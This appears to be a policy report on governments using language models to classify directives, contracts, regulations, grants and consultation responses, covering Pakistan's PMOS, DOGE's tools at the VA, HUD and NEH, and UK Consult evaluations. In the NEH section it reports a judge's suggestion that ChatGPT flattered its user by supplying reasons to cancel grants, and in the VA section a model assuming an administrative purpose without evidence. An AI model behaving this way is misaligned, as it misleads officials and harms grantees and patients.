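A rough calculation shows how long the effect of one mistake could last. It assumes that the first label is wrong and that, for each later order of the same kind, the system copies the label of a randomly chosen earlier order 80% of the time. Otherwise it makes a fresh judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time. On average, 70% of the first ten labels would be wrong, and 48% of the first hundred. If the system judged every order after the first afresh, the figures would be 19% and 11%. The copying rate is invented and may be much too high for a real office, but the example shows that copying can make the share of wrong labels in a repository much higher than the model's own 10% error rate.

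Following precedent can be sensible because it keeps decisions consistent, and clerks have long looked up how their predecessors handled similar letters. If someone corrects the first label, the loop will spread the correction to later labels, just as it would spread an error. Whether errors are corrected therefore depends largely on whether anyone has a reason to object and whether PMOS lets them change the record.

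When a directive is assigned to the wrong lead ministry, someone usually has a reason to complain. Commerce, for example, will not want to answer for a fault in another ministry's portal. A directive wrongly marked complete is more dangerous because it draws no such complaint. The assistant might later advise that paying 90% of refund claims by number was enough last time, and a standard that nobody chose would become the usual one.

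The designers could prevent much of this by recording where each value came from and hiding unreviewed labels from the assistant. The labels on the first batch of directives deserve the most attention, since they could be copied to every later order. In Pakistan, the ministries had about a week to upload that batch.

### Who could check PMOS under Pakistani law

The Rules of Business, 1973, govern how Pakistan's federal ministries deal with each other. A new clause, 14-B, requires federal bodies to consult the IT ministry on decisions about AI, cybersecurity and the protection of government data, according to Pakistan Times' *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI*. Consultation is weaker than approval, because a body can ignore the advice it receives. The IT ministry is also unlikely to criticize this system. At the launch, the prime minister thanked the IT minister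 and the ministry's secretary for their work in developing it.

The PDA has a similar conflict. Committee amendments to the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill, the law behind the agency, make the PDA responsible for overseeing AI and data governance, setting standards and enforcing compliance, according to a text from the National Assembly of Pakistan. The agency that built PMOS would also write and enforce the standards for it. Under the same text, the prime minister appoints the agency's chair and members. He also heads the commission that directs the digital programme, according to Hamza's *Pakistan approves Digital Nation Bill despite resistance from Khan's party*.

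The law creates a separate oversight committee that must include private-sector experts. But the IT minister heads it, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Senate Committee on Information Technology and Telecommunication approves Digital Nation Pakistan Bill*, which puts the word "impartial" in quotation marks. None of these bodies is a convincing forum in Bovens's sense, since each answers to the prime minister or helped build the system.

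Parliament is further removed, but its members can put questions to the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Questions for Oral Answers and Their Replies* (2026) records one such question, from May 2026, about losses from cloudbursts. A member could also ask how often officials override the model, but the minister could answer only if someone had kept count.

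Pakistan's Right of Access to Information Act 2017 might let a citizen request the prompt, or the label on a particular directive, but it is unclear whether officials would treat an AI label as a public record or as internal advice. A citizen also has to know that a directive exists before asking about it.

Data protection law helps even less. Pakistan still had no comprehensive data protection statute as of March 2026 (Amanat, 2026, *Why Pakistan Is Stalling On Data Protection*). This matters because directives and the replies to them can contain a lot of personal information. In 2019, for example, Imran Khan's office ordered ministries to list officials who were eligible for promotion but had not been promoted. PMOS also records which secretaries are late.

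The government may be planning to go further. Unnamed officials told Pakistan Today that a planned AI platform would help track employees' productivity (*Govt to Launch ChatGPT-like AI to Monitor Ministries*, 2026). The article does not name PMOS, but it appeared the day after the June demonstration. In October the prime minister told ministries to digitise their data and supply it to a national data centre, and praised work on universal medical records, according to The Express Tribune's *PM orders ministries to push digitisation* (2026). That report does not connect the data centre with PMOS. The missing statute would matter far more if the government ever connected the two.

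Pakistan's lawmakers have been working on a data protection law for years. The Personal Data Protection Bill dates from February 2023 and follows European law, according to The News' *Senate panel discusses safeguarding citizens personal data*. The same Senate panel has also considered a bill to regulate AI. During the Senate's debate on the PDA, Senator Palwasha Khan objected that the government was putting its digital programme ahead of data protection.

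Pakistan's draft data protection bill would require anyone processing critical personal data to do so on servers in the country, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). This could rule out a foreign-hosted model for some directives. But the bill might do little to restrain the government. Biometric Update's *Pakistan data protection bill approaches vote and draws criticism from Privacy International* quotes Privacy International, a campaign group, as saying that the 2023 version contained "vague exceptions" that would let the government evade responsibility. The group also doubted that the new regulator would be independent enough to enforce the law.

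### Mongolia's 388 decisions

Mongolia's Independent Authority Against Corruption has started using AI to check the orders, decisions and regulations of state bodies for conflicts with the law, conflicts of interest and unnecessary procedural steps, according to Digital Watch's *Mongolia anti-corruption authority adopts AI system for decision monitoring*. The authority uses Tus Solution's tuss.io platform to check the orders themselves rather than whether ministries have carried them out.

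These tasks differ in difficulty. The model finds conflicts with the law by comparing two texts, and a lawyer can check the result by reading both. Whether a procedural step is unnecessary is a matter of opinion. A conflict of interest usually depends on facts outside the order, such as who owns the company that benefits from it, so a model that has only the order and the statute book will miss most of them.

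The authority reports that 152 of the 388 decisions and rules it has monitored, or 39%, have changed or lost their legal force over the past three years. This figure does not show what the AI contributed. The authority has only "started using" the platform, so its staff may have done most of the three years' work without it.

Even if the platform had read all 388 texts, readers could not calculate its accuracy from the two totals. Suppose every change corrected a real fault and there were no other faults. If the platform flagged 200 texts, including 120 of the 152 that later changed, its precision would be 60% and its recall 79%. If it flagged 130 texts, including only 30 of the 152, and staff found the rest themselves, its precision would be 23% and its recall 20%. The authority would report 388 and 152 in both cases.

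A change to an order is also weak evidence that the order was faulty. A state body might amend a lawful order to avoid a dispute with the anti-corruption authority or because its policy has changed, while another might keep an unlawful order and defend it. To measure the platform's contribution, the authority would have to publish how many texts the platform flagged, how many of those flags its lawyers accepted, and how many faults they found in a sample of texts the platform had passed.

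### Albania's comparison with EU law

Albania wants to join the European Union, so it must bring its laws into line with the EU's. Its National Agency of Information Society has a tool for this, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The tool translates EU acts into Albanian and compares them with national law to find gaps and contradictions. It also drafts new provisions and produces tables that show how far Albanian law complies, according to the World Bank's *AI Use in Public Services*, a collection of country examples.

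The reported accuracy of over 95% applies only to the translation. The World Bank does not explain how this was measured, and it gives no accuracy figure for the legal comparison, which is the harder task. A translation with most of its words right can still lose a legal duty, for example if the Albanian text has "may" where the EU act has "must".

Such an error could pass through all four steps. The tool might mistranslate a duty as an option, find that Albanian law already offers the option, draft no amendment and mark the provision as compliant. Because each step would be consistent with the one before it, a reviewer who started from the compliance table would see nothing wrong. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the entries with the EU text in an original language.

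Most of the results so far concern training. Albania has trained 421 of the 656 invited members of its Inter-Institutional Working Group for European Integration. The World Bank lists the system as fully implemented but does not report how many contradictions the system has found or how many of them were real. The main difficulty has been uneven source material, including differences in legal language and document structure.

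### When the checker stands outside

The Mongolian authority did not write the orders it examines and gains nothing from declaring them lawful. The Albanian agency belongs to a government that wants to join the EU, so it has an interest in a table that shows most provisions as compliant. But the EU has reason to read the same texts critically before it admits a new member. Pakistan's Prime Minister's Office is an outsider when it judges whether the finance ministry has done its work, but it is judging itself when a dispute is about whether its own directive was clear or its deadline sensible. It may also want to report that ministries are completing most of the prime minister's directives.

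An outside checker has biases too. An anti-corruption authority gets credit for finding faults, so it may tolerate a model that flags too many orders. Those errors tend to be noticed, because a state body that is unfairly accused can cite the statute and object. An unlawful order that the model fails to flag is much harder to notice, as is a directive wrongly marked complete. Neither the authority's independence nor its use of a private firm's platform solves that problem, and outsiders may find the platform as hard to audit as PMOS.

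The World Bank reports that South Korea's labour ministry has a tool that reads the workplace rules employers submit, flags provisions that break labour law and cites the relevant legal standard. Inspectors and employers can check that standard before accepting a flag, which makes objections easier. PMOS could similarly quote the sentence in the directive that supports each label. If no sentence supported a deadline, the official would know that the model had supplied it.

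In Argentina, outsiders can also check the labels. A criminal court in Buenos Aires and Fundar, which developed the tool, use AI to extract facts from court rulings on gender-based violence, such as the type of violence and the relationship between the parties. People validate the results, and the project publishes them as open data. It has also released 6,569 rulings and made the software open source, so researchers can compare a label with the text of the ruling. A prime minister's office could not publish every directive, because some concern security or private individuals, but it could let the auditor general compare a random sample of labels with the original orders.

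## United States: contracts, regulations and grants sorted by language models

In executive orders in January and February 2025, President Donald Trump told US federal agencies to end grants for diversity programmes and to review their contracts and grants for possible cuts within 30 days. Carrying out these directives meant reading tens of thousands of documents. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump created and Elon Musk ran until May 2025, used language models for much of the reading. They used the models to label which contracts, regulations and grants to eliminate among those to which a directive might apply, whereas Pakistan's model processes the prime minister's directives themselves.

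Outsiders know far more about these systems than about PMOS because some of the prompts and many of the labels became public. They can often trace a bad label to its cause: the model had seen too little of the document, the prompt used an undefined term, or the model got plain facts wrong. Other labels were accurate but served a goal that many people reject, a problem that even a perfect classifier would not fix.

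### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the VA for DOGE on 17 March 2025. According to an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica (2025), he finished the first version of a tool for sorting the VA's contracts the next day, using AI to write some of the code. Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, though the VA puts the number at 76,000.

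The tool processed each contract twice, using prompts reproduced in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. In the first pass, the model received the opening 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate, and extracted facts such as the supplier and the total value. In the second, it used the same text to classify the contract as "munchable", Lavingia's word for dispensable, or not. The opening pages of a VA contract contain only sparse summary information. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already signed a contract for.

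The second prompt ranked contracts by their distance from patient care. "Level 0" was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and "Level 1" was necessary consultants whom the VA could not replace with its own staff. The model had to spare both. A contract was munchable if it was "multiple layers removed from veterans care", if employees could easily take over the service, or if it was related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual American name for policies meant to widen opportunities for under-represented groups. The prompt also listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection to spare, and a longer set of "soft services" to cut.

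The prompt told the model to spare IT infrastructure "directly supporting patient care", but did not say how to treat the many things a hospital depends on less directly. The model marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable" because it was several layers removed from patients and staff could probably provide it themselves. The rule was bad, but this was a defensible way to apply it. In another case, the rule was clearer and the model seems not to have followed it. The prompt exempted audits of medical billing, but the model flagged a contract that it described as essential to accurate records and billing, on the grounds that this was a "soft service".

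The model also marked as munchable a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to move patients. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices, and the prompt exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment. But the model had entered "not found" in every field, apparently because the opening pages contained nothing useful. Its explanation was that, without evidence of a medical purpose, it could assume an administrative one. Lavingia's first prompt had allowed "Not found" for missing facts. His second reserved "N/A" for modifications to existing contracts, so the model had no proper way to report that it could not judge.

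The model made mistakes even when extracting contract values, which only requires finding the right number in a document. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Some documents contained several dollar amounts and the model picked the wrong one, while others were outdated versions of the contract. Lavingia did not need a model for this step, because public databases already held the correct values. He acknowledged that his approach had caused errors but said VA staff later corrected them. These errors would have been easy to notice, because sorting the spreadsheet by value would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times.

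The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of those to the tool's list. One of the matched contracts paid for the upkeep of a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid for blood sample analysis. Even if all 600 had been on the list, the VA would have cancelled less than a third of the flagged contracts. Reviewers may have rejected most of the flags or not reached them yet.

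Lavingia defended the tool as a first sort. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He gave VA staff a list with the contracts marked "munchable" at the top, and said that no contract ended "without human review". Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He said the department would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

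VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions, though these reviews may have been thorough. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only hours to defend a contract in at most 255 characters, or about 40 words. If the same limit applied to Lavingia's list, a nurse manager would have had about two sentences to explain why the hospital needed its ceiling lifts.

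The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because the VA's own staff could supposedly do the work. But the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. This information was not in the contracts, so even a model given their full text could not have determined whether staff would be available to take over the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that such services are cheaper to contract out and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

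### Regulations that no statute requires

In a slide deck dated 1 July 2025, DOGE also proposed running all federal regulations, about 200,000, through an AI tool to find those that the law no longer required. It expected to drop about 100,000, mostly through the tool "with some staff feedback", according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a blog post that quotes the Washington Post. The target date was the first anniversary of Trump's second inauguration, in January 2026, according to News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*.

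The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was an early user. DOGE claimed that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The Daily Beast reported this as the deletion of more than a thousand regulations, which is almost certainly wrong. A decision can be to keep a section, and an agency normally has to publish a proposed change and consider public comments before it can repeal a regulation.

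HUD's version was called SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. Bracken reported in *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* that Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. The tool recommended that HUD keep, delete or partly delete each rule. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that attorneys would review the suggestions and agency staff would make the final decision. DOGE told HUD employees that SweetREX would "automate all the most time-consuming steps in deregulation" and leave them in control.

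HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains the instructions for reviewers, who work in a spreadsheet with one section of a regulation in each row. Reviewers first say whether a statute requires the section. They may type only in the yellow cells, because the system ignores changes elsewhere. If they want something that the examples do not cover, they explain it as they would to a co-worker, and the language model adds it to the draft. Major revisions, replacements and additions have to go into the draft rule by hand.

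This is a real power of override, and HUD documented it better than Pakistan has documented anything similar. But the spreadsheet makes deleting a rule easier than improving one, because a lawyer who thinks a section is outdated but worth repairing has to draft the changes outside it. The one-row-per-section layout could also hide how sections depend on each other. For example, a section that only defines "household" might look unnecessary even though a dozen others use the word.

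The tool's main criterion, whether a statute requires a rule, is also narrow. A statute can permit a rule and leave the choice to the agency, so a rule correctly labelled "not required" may still be lawful and useful, and deleting it is a policy choice. For example, HUD's regulations ban sex discrimination in mortgage assistance. Correctly labelling each section of such a rule as required or not required by statute would not show whether tenants and home buyers are better off with it.

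In its materials, DOGE told users to judge compliance partly by *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to use their own judgement about whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority. A source quoted in Lambert's FedScoop report, *DOGE Pitched AI-fueled 'regulation Extermination' Tool to HUD*, doubted that an AI tool could determine compliance with rules so open to interpretation. Judges disagree about such questions, so there may be no agreed answer against which to score the model.

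The Daily Beast reported that a staff member at one agency that tested the tool said it had made several errors, and TechSpot reported in its headline that the tool had misread the law. The employee could count only the errors he or she noticed, so the low count of several errors in 1,083 decisions may understate the total. DOGE does not appear to have published an error rate.

Using the tool was compatible with proper checking. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each of the 1,083 sections, the work would take about 540 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nearly seven lawyers, which HUD could have managed. At the same rate, 200,000 regulations would take 100,000 hours, roughly 50 years of one person's work, which the federal government could easily manage if it spread the task over many agencies. The pressure came from the deadline, which left agencies about six months.

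That deadline had passed by the time the HUD documents came out in 2026. The documents describe plans from the previous summer, so they cannot show how many rules HUD later repealed. It is unclear how close the government came to 100,000 or which agencies still use the tool.

### Humanities grants and a one-line prompt

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research and public projects in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, authors and other grantees sued. The federal judge who heard the case, McMahon (2026), gives the most detailed account of the cancellations in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

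NEH staff first rated each grant from the Biden administration "low", "medium", "high" or "N/A" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", the categories in Trump's orders. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

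Fox then went back to the grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to start with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts, saying it would offer insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. Its explanation only restated that the industry had influenced officials, ended with "#DEI", and exceeded the length limit at nearly 180 characters. ChatGPT said a plan to digitise old flap books, which have moving paper parts, promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

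McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, since language models tend to go along with their users. But the wording of the prompt could explain many of the labels on its own. Most humanities projects concern some group of people and their culture, so a broad reading of "at all" would count them as related to diversity. The plastics label is harder to explain this way. Running the same descriptions again with a written definition of DEI and without the words "at all" could help to separate the two explanations.

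Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and gave the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. He testified that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for this work, and he disagreed with several examples that lawyers showed him. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had read the short descriptions but none of the grant applications.

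On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. This reversed the usual roles in decision support, because the official whom Congress had put in charge only advised the people running the tool, who made the decision.

ChatGPT's labels probably gave DOGE a reason for cancelling many grants that it would have cancelled without them. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97%. At that rate, a "no" from ChatGPT could not have protected many grants. McDonald's email suggests that the lists included some grants whose own entries showed no link to DEI. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear that they also wanted to end grants that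 did not fit the new administration's priorities.

The grantees did not receive even that reason. DOGE staff wrote a form letter and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. They wrote that the NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction in furtherance of the President’s agenda". They also claimed that the grant failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had made such a finding about any particular recipient. The version that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The scholar working on ancient Jewish manuscripts could easily have rebutted the label, but had no way of knowing it existed.

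McMahon ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026. She found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also found that the undisputed evidence showed DOGE had cancelled the NEH grants, and that it had no legal authority over them. The government must withdraw the letters but does not have to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. On the day of the ruling, it was not clear whether the government would appeal.

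The government had argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government’s chosen instrument for purposes of this project" (quoted in WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026) and that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. The court was a forum in Bovens's sense because it could compel officials to explain what they had done and could undo it.

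In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia wrote of his time at the VA that DOGE had no direct authority, and that agency heads made the decisions while DOGE served as the "fall guy". That may have been true at the VA, but at the NEH DOGE made the decisions and the agency head took the blame because his name was on the letters.

### Four faults and their remedies

The four kinds of fault often occur together in a single label, but they need different remedies and show up in different records.

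| Fault | Example | Records that reveal it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing context | The model read 10,000 characters of a contract, or a short description of a grant | The code, or testimony about what the model received | Supply the whole file, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer |
| Undefined category | "DEI", "necessary consultants" | The prompt | Write a definition and test it on examples |
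| Factual error | About 1,100 contracts valued at $34 million each | The outputs, compared with the original documents | Use reliable data where it exists, and check a sample |
| Contested goal | Ending grants because of their subject, or halving the number of regulations | The executive orders, slides and testimony | Argument in politics and the courts |

Someone who has only the prompt can find the undefined terms but cannot count the errors. ProPublica was able to find the $34 million value because it had both the code and the list of flagged contracts. For the regulation tool, the public has a description of the procedure but few of the results. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the tool lacked context, but the evidence of errors comes from what staff told reporters.

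Newer models would remove some of these faults. A model that can read a whole contract would probably have identified the ceiling lifts as safety equipment and would be less likely to pick the wrong dollar amount. But Fox never wrote down what he meant by DEI, so the model would still have to infer it.

Better classification could make a contested policy more damaging. Congress told the NEH to support work on the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, and Fox used "tribal" as a search term for grants to cancel. A perfect classifier would have picked out exactly the projects that Congress had told the agency to support. McMahon held that the government may not treat Black civil-rights history or Jewish testimony about the Holocaust as a sign of waste, according to Truthout's *Fed Judge Rules DOGE Illegally and “Blatantly” Used DEI Terms*. That objection applies even if every label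 is correct. She had already blocked the cancellations in 2025, before the court knew about the use of ChatGPT.

The administration's position has some merit, since voters elect a president partly to change what the government pays for, and a new administration may set its own funding priorities. McMahon accepts this, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, but says it does not allow the government to suppress ideas it dislikes. Cutting VA contracts raises no comparable free speech problem. An administration that wants fewer contractors may look for contracts to cut, and the tool's mistakes do not settle whether that goal is right.

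DOGE's corrections to its tools mostly made them flag more. Lavingia's prompt included clarifications based on "past analysis errors", and each one told the model to flag something it had previously spared. He thought a colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. Fox ran ChatGPT on grants that NEH staff had already cleared, which could only add grants to the list. If a second check of 1,000 cleared grants wrongly flags one in ten, it adds 100 mistakes and removes none from the first round. A fair check would also have reviewed the grants that staff had rated "high".

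### How the records came out

The public learned about these tools from a leak, a lawsuit and freedom of information requests, largely because the people who could have objected sooner did not know that a model was involved. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the VA had not disclosed that AI helped choose which contracts to cut. Democrats in Congress asked the department for details of the cancelled contracts but did not get them. VA employees spoke to ProPublica anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. After the investigation appeared, lawmakers questioned the department's use of AI, and Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's "stonewalling" left him with no confidence that it had checked the cancelled contracts properly.

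DOGE's legal status made it harder to get records. In other cases, the government argued that DOGE is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because it only advises the president. But the government had also claimed that DOGE was an agency when that allowed its staff to work inside other departments. McMahon recounts that one court described DOGE under this argument as "not an agency when it is burdensome but an agency when it is convenient". HUD cannot claim this exemption, which may be why the clearest documents about a DOGE tool concern the housing department.

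In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None of them mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or DOGE's role, or explained how the grants were chosen. In December 2025, the court ruled that this could not be the whole record and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. Judge McMahon concluded that it had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for the rest in good faith.

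In 2025 the court found the claim that DOGE lacked authority too weak to support an early injunction. A year later, the grantees won on that claim because they now had emails and testimony in evidence. In *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, also credits the depositions and records with revealing what DOGE staff had done.

Litigation can force a government to disclose information that journalists can only request, but it is slow and requires a plaintiff whose complaint a court will hear. Thirteen months passed between the letters and the final ruling. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant to write about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, and says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university for the project. A veteran whose hospital lost a research contract would find it much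 harder to show a court how the label had harmed them.

Lavingia had published his code in late March 2025, more than two months before ProPublica's investigation. He says that he asked Musk for permission at a staff meeting, and that Musk agreed because it fitted DOGE's stated aim of transparency. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May, shortly after he gave a magazine interview about his work. The code was useful to the firms whose contracts the tool was used to assess, although it did not reveal the $34 million errors on its own. Several VA contractors wrote to Lavingia to ask why they had lost a contract or how to keep one. Some of them may have wanted to learn which words would get a contract past the model. They were the only people outside the government known to have questioned a label while the VA was still deciding what to cancel.

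## United Kingdom: checking an AI classifier against human reviewers

The British government has tested an AI classifier called Consult against human reviewers several times and published the results. Consult sorts responses to public consultations, in which a ministry asks for views on a proposal before deciding. It does not process directives, but it works much as a classification layer for them would, and officials can correct its labels.

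An error matters less in a consultation than in a directive tracker, though. Ministries mainly want to know which views are common, so a few hundred scattered mistakes may not affect the findings. A directive tracker sends reminders and closes files based on individual labels.

### How Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to replace slow manual work. Officials or contractors normally read some of the responses, agree on a list of themes, and then tag every response by hand.

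DSIT's *Consult*, a technical record from May 2025, describes a chain of prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The software first adds background to the consultation question so it makes sense on its own. The model then labels each answer as for or against the proposal and suggests topics for each batch of answers. Further prompts merge duplicate topics and reword the list in neutral terms. After officials edit the list, the model processes each answer again, assigns it any number of topics, and writes a reason for its choice.

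The first live test was a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four officials helped edit the themes. They read the proposed list, a longer list from before the final merging, and three example responses for each theme. The team increased this to ten examples when the officials asked for more. The officials discussed changes as a group, an engineer made them, and the cycle repeated several times. For example, the officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic, because they knew what the policy decisions would require.

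The officials were happy with the final list but found the editing exhausting, partly because they could not change the list after signing it off. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations.

Six officials then divided the responses among themselves and checked the labels. The screen showed each response beside the list of themes, with the AI's choices already ticked. They changed any ticks that seemed wrong and saved the result. The median check took 23 seconds.

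### How often people agreed with the AI

Before the Scottish consultation, DSIT tested Consult on an old one. Two policy advisers who knew the subject each labelled the themes in 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided which labels were correct. The AI's themes matched the senior adviser's 62% of the time. The two advisers matched the senior adviser 70–73% of the time, but matched each other only 62% of the time. The AI took three minutes, compared with six hours for the human reviewers, who also made 29 procedural mistakes in 1,200 responses, such as skipping one.

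The later tests use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response, and the AI assigns only A. Precision is 1, because the AI's only label was right, and recall is 0.5, because it found one of the two themes. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.5), or 0.67. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the scores.

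In Scotland the average score was 0.76, and the officials left the AI's classification unchanged for 60% of responses. Makinson and colleagues call this score "good" using rules of thumb from a few websites, whose thresholds for "good" differ. A better standard is how well two people agree with each other. That figure was 0.81 in an earlier test, but the Scottish test had only one reviewer per response, so it could not measure agreement between reviewers.

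The next large user was the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked only a sample. Consult's F1 scores were 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, and the F1 score between the two groups was 0.74.

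The press release gives more prominence to a different comparison, in which Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match while each group had one. If "agreed" means choosing identical themes, the groups differed on 45 of every 100 responses, so Consult can have matched exactly one group on at most 45. It can have matched both groups on at most 55, so it must have matched exactly one on at least 28. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore between about 61% and 69%, which is still higher than 55%, but by much less than the press release suggests.

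Campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees supplied 48,345 of the 50,114 responses, according to the Independent Water Commission (2025). Policy experts, not Consult, analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. These submissions were probably the hardest to sort, so the test provides little evidence of how Consult would handle a ministry's long progress report.

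The largest test concerned reforms to disability benefits and employment support at the Department for Work and Pensions. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses in two phases. In the first, two people independently reviewed the AI's labels on each of 1,000 responses per question, across 17 questions. The two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, with an F1 score of 0.710. In the second, one person reviewed each response, up to 5,000 per question, and the AI's themes were left unchanged for 73% of responses, with an F1 score of 0.816. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were more similar to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other.

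### The effect of showing people the AI's answer

In the Scottish and benefits tests, reviewers saw the AI's themes before choosing their own. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen (anchoring), and accepting the AI's answer takes less effort than changing it. The scores therefore measure how often reviewers objected to the AI's labels. They might have chosen different labels more often if they had not seen the AI's first. Reviewers in a formal test may also be more careful than usual. In Poland, officials who could override a computer's classification seldom did.

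Another weakness of the benefits test is that its two scores come from different phases. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases, and clearer themes would make it easier for anyone to agree, so the AI's higher score could partly reflect a better list of themes.

Responses from a separate online campaign about the same reforms suggest that the phase can greatly affect the AI's score. In the first phase, the AI scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 or so that the reviewers scored against each other, though the difference may be due to chance. In the second phase, the AI scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls these results encouraging but does not explain why the score nearly doubled.

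The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute and tested it both ways. In the blind test, people labelled the responses without seeing the AI's answers. The results are in the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

| Test | Responses reviewed | Did people see the AI's labels first? | F1, AI and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
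| Scottish cosmetic procedures | All, by one reviewer each | Yes | 0.76 |
| Disability benefits, second phase | 70,738 | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport, blind test | 9,098 | No | 0.75 |
| Transport, live pilots | 720 | Yes | 0.93 |

Anchoring probably explains some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.93, but not necessarily all of it. The two transport tests used different consultations, and most of the live responses came from a project that used upgraded models. An evaluator could measure anchoring by hiding the ticks from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups' labels.

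### Rare views

Consult performed worst on responses that did not fit any theme on the list. In Scotland, the AI used the label "Other" 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which the AI had wrongly applied to people who gave an unusual reason.

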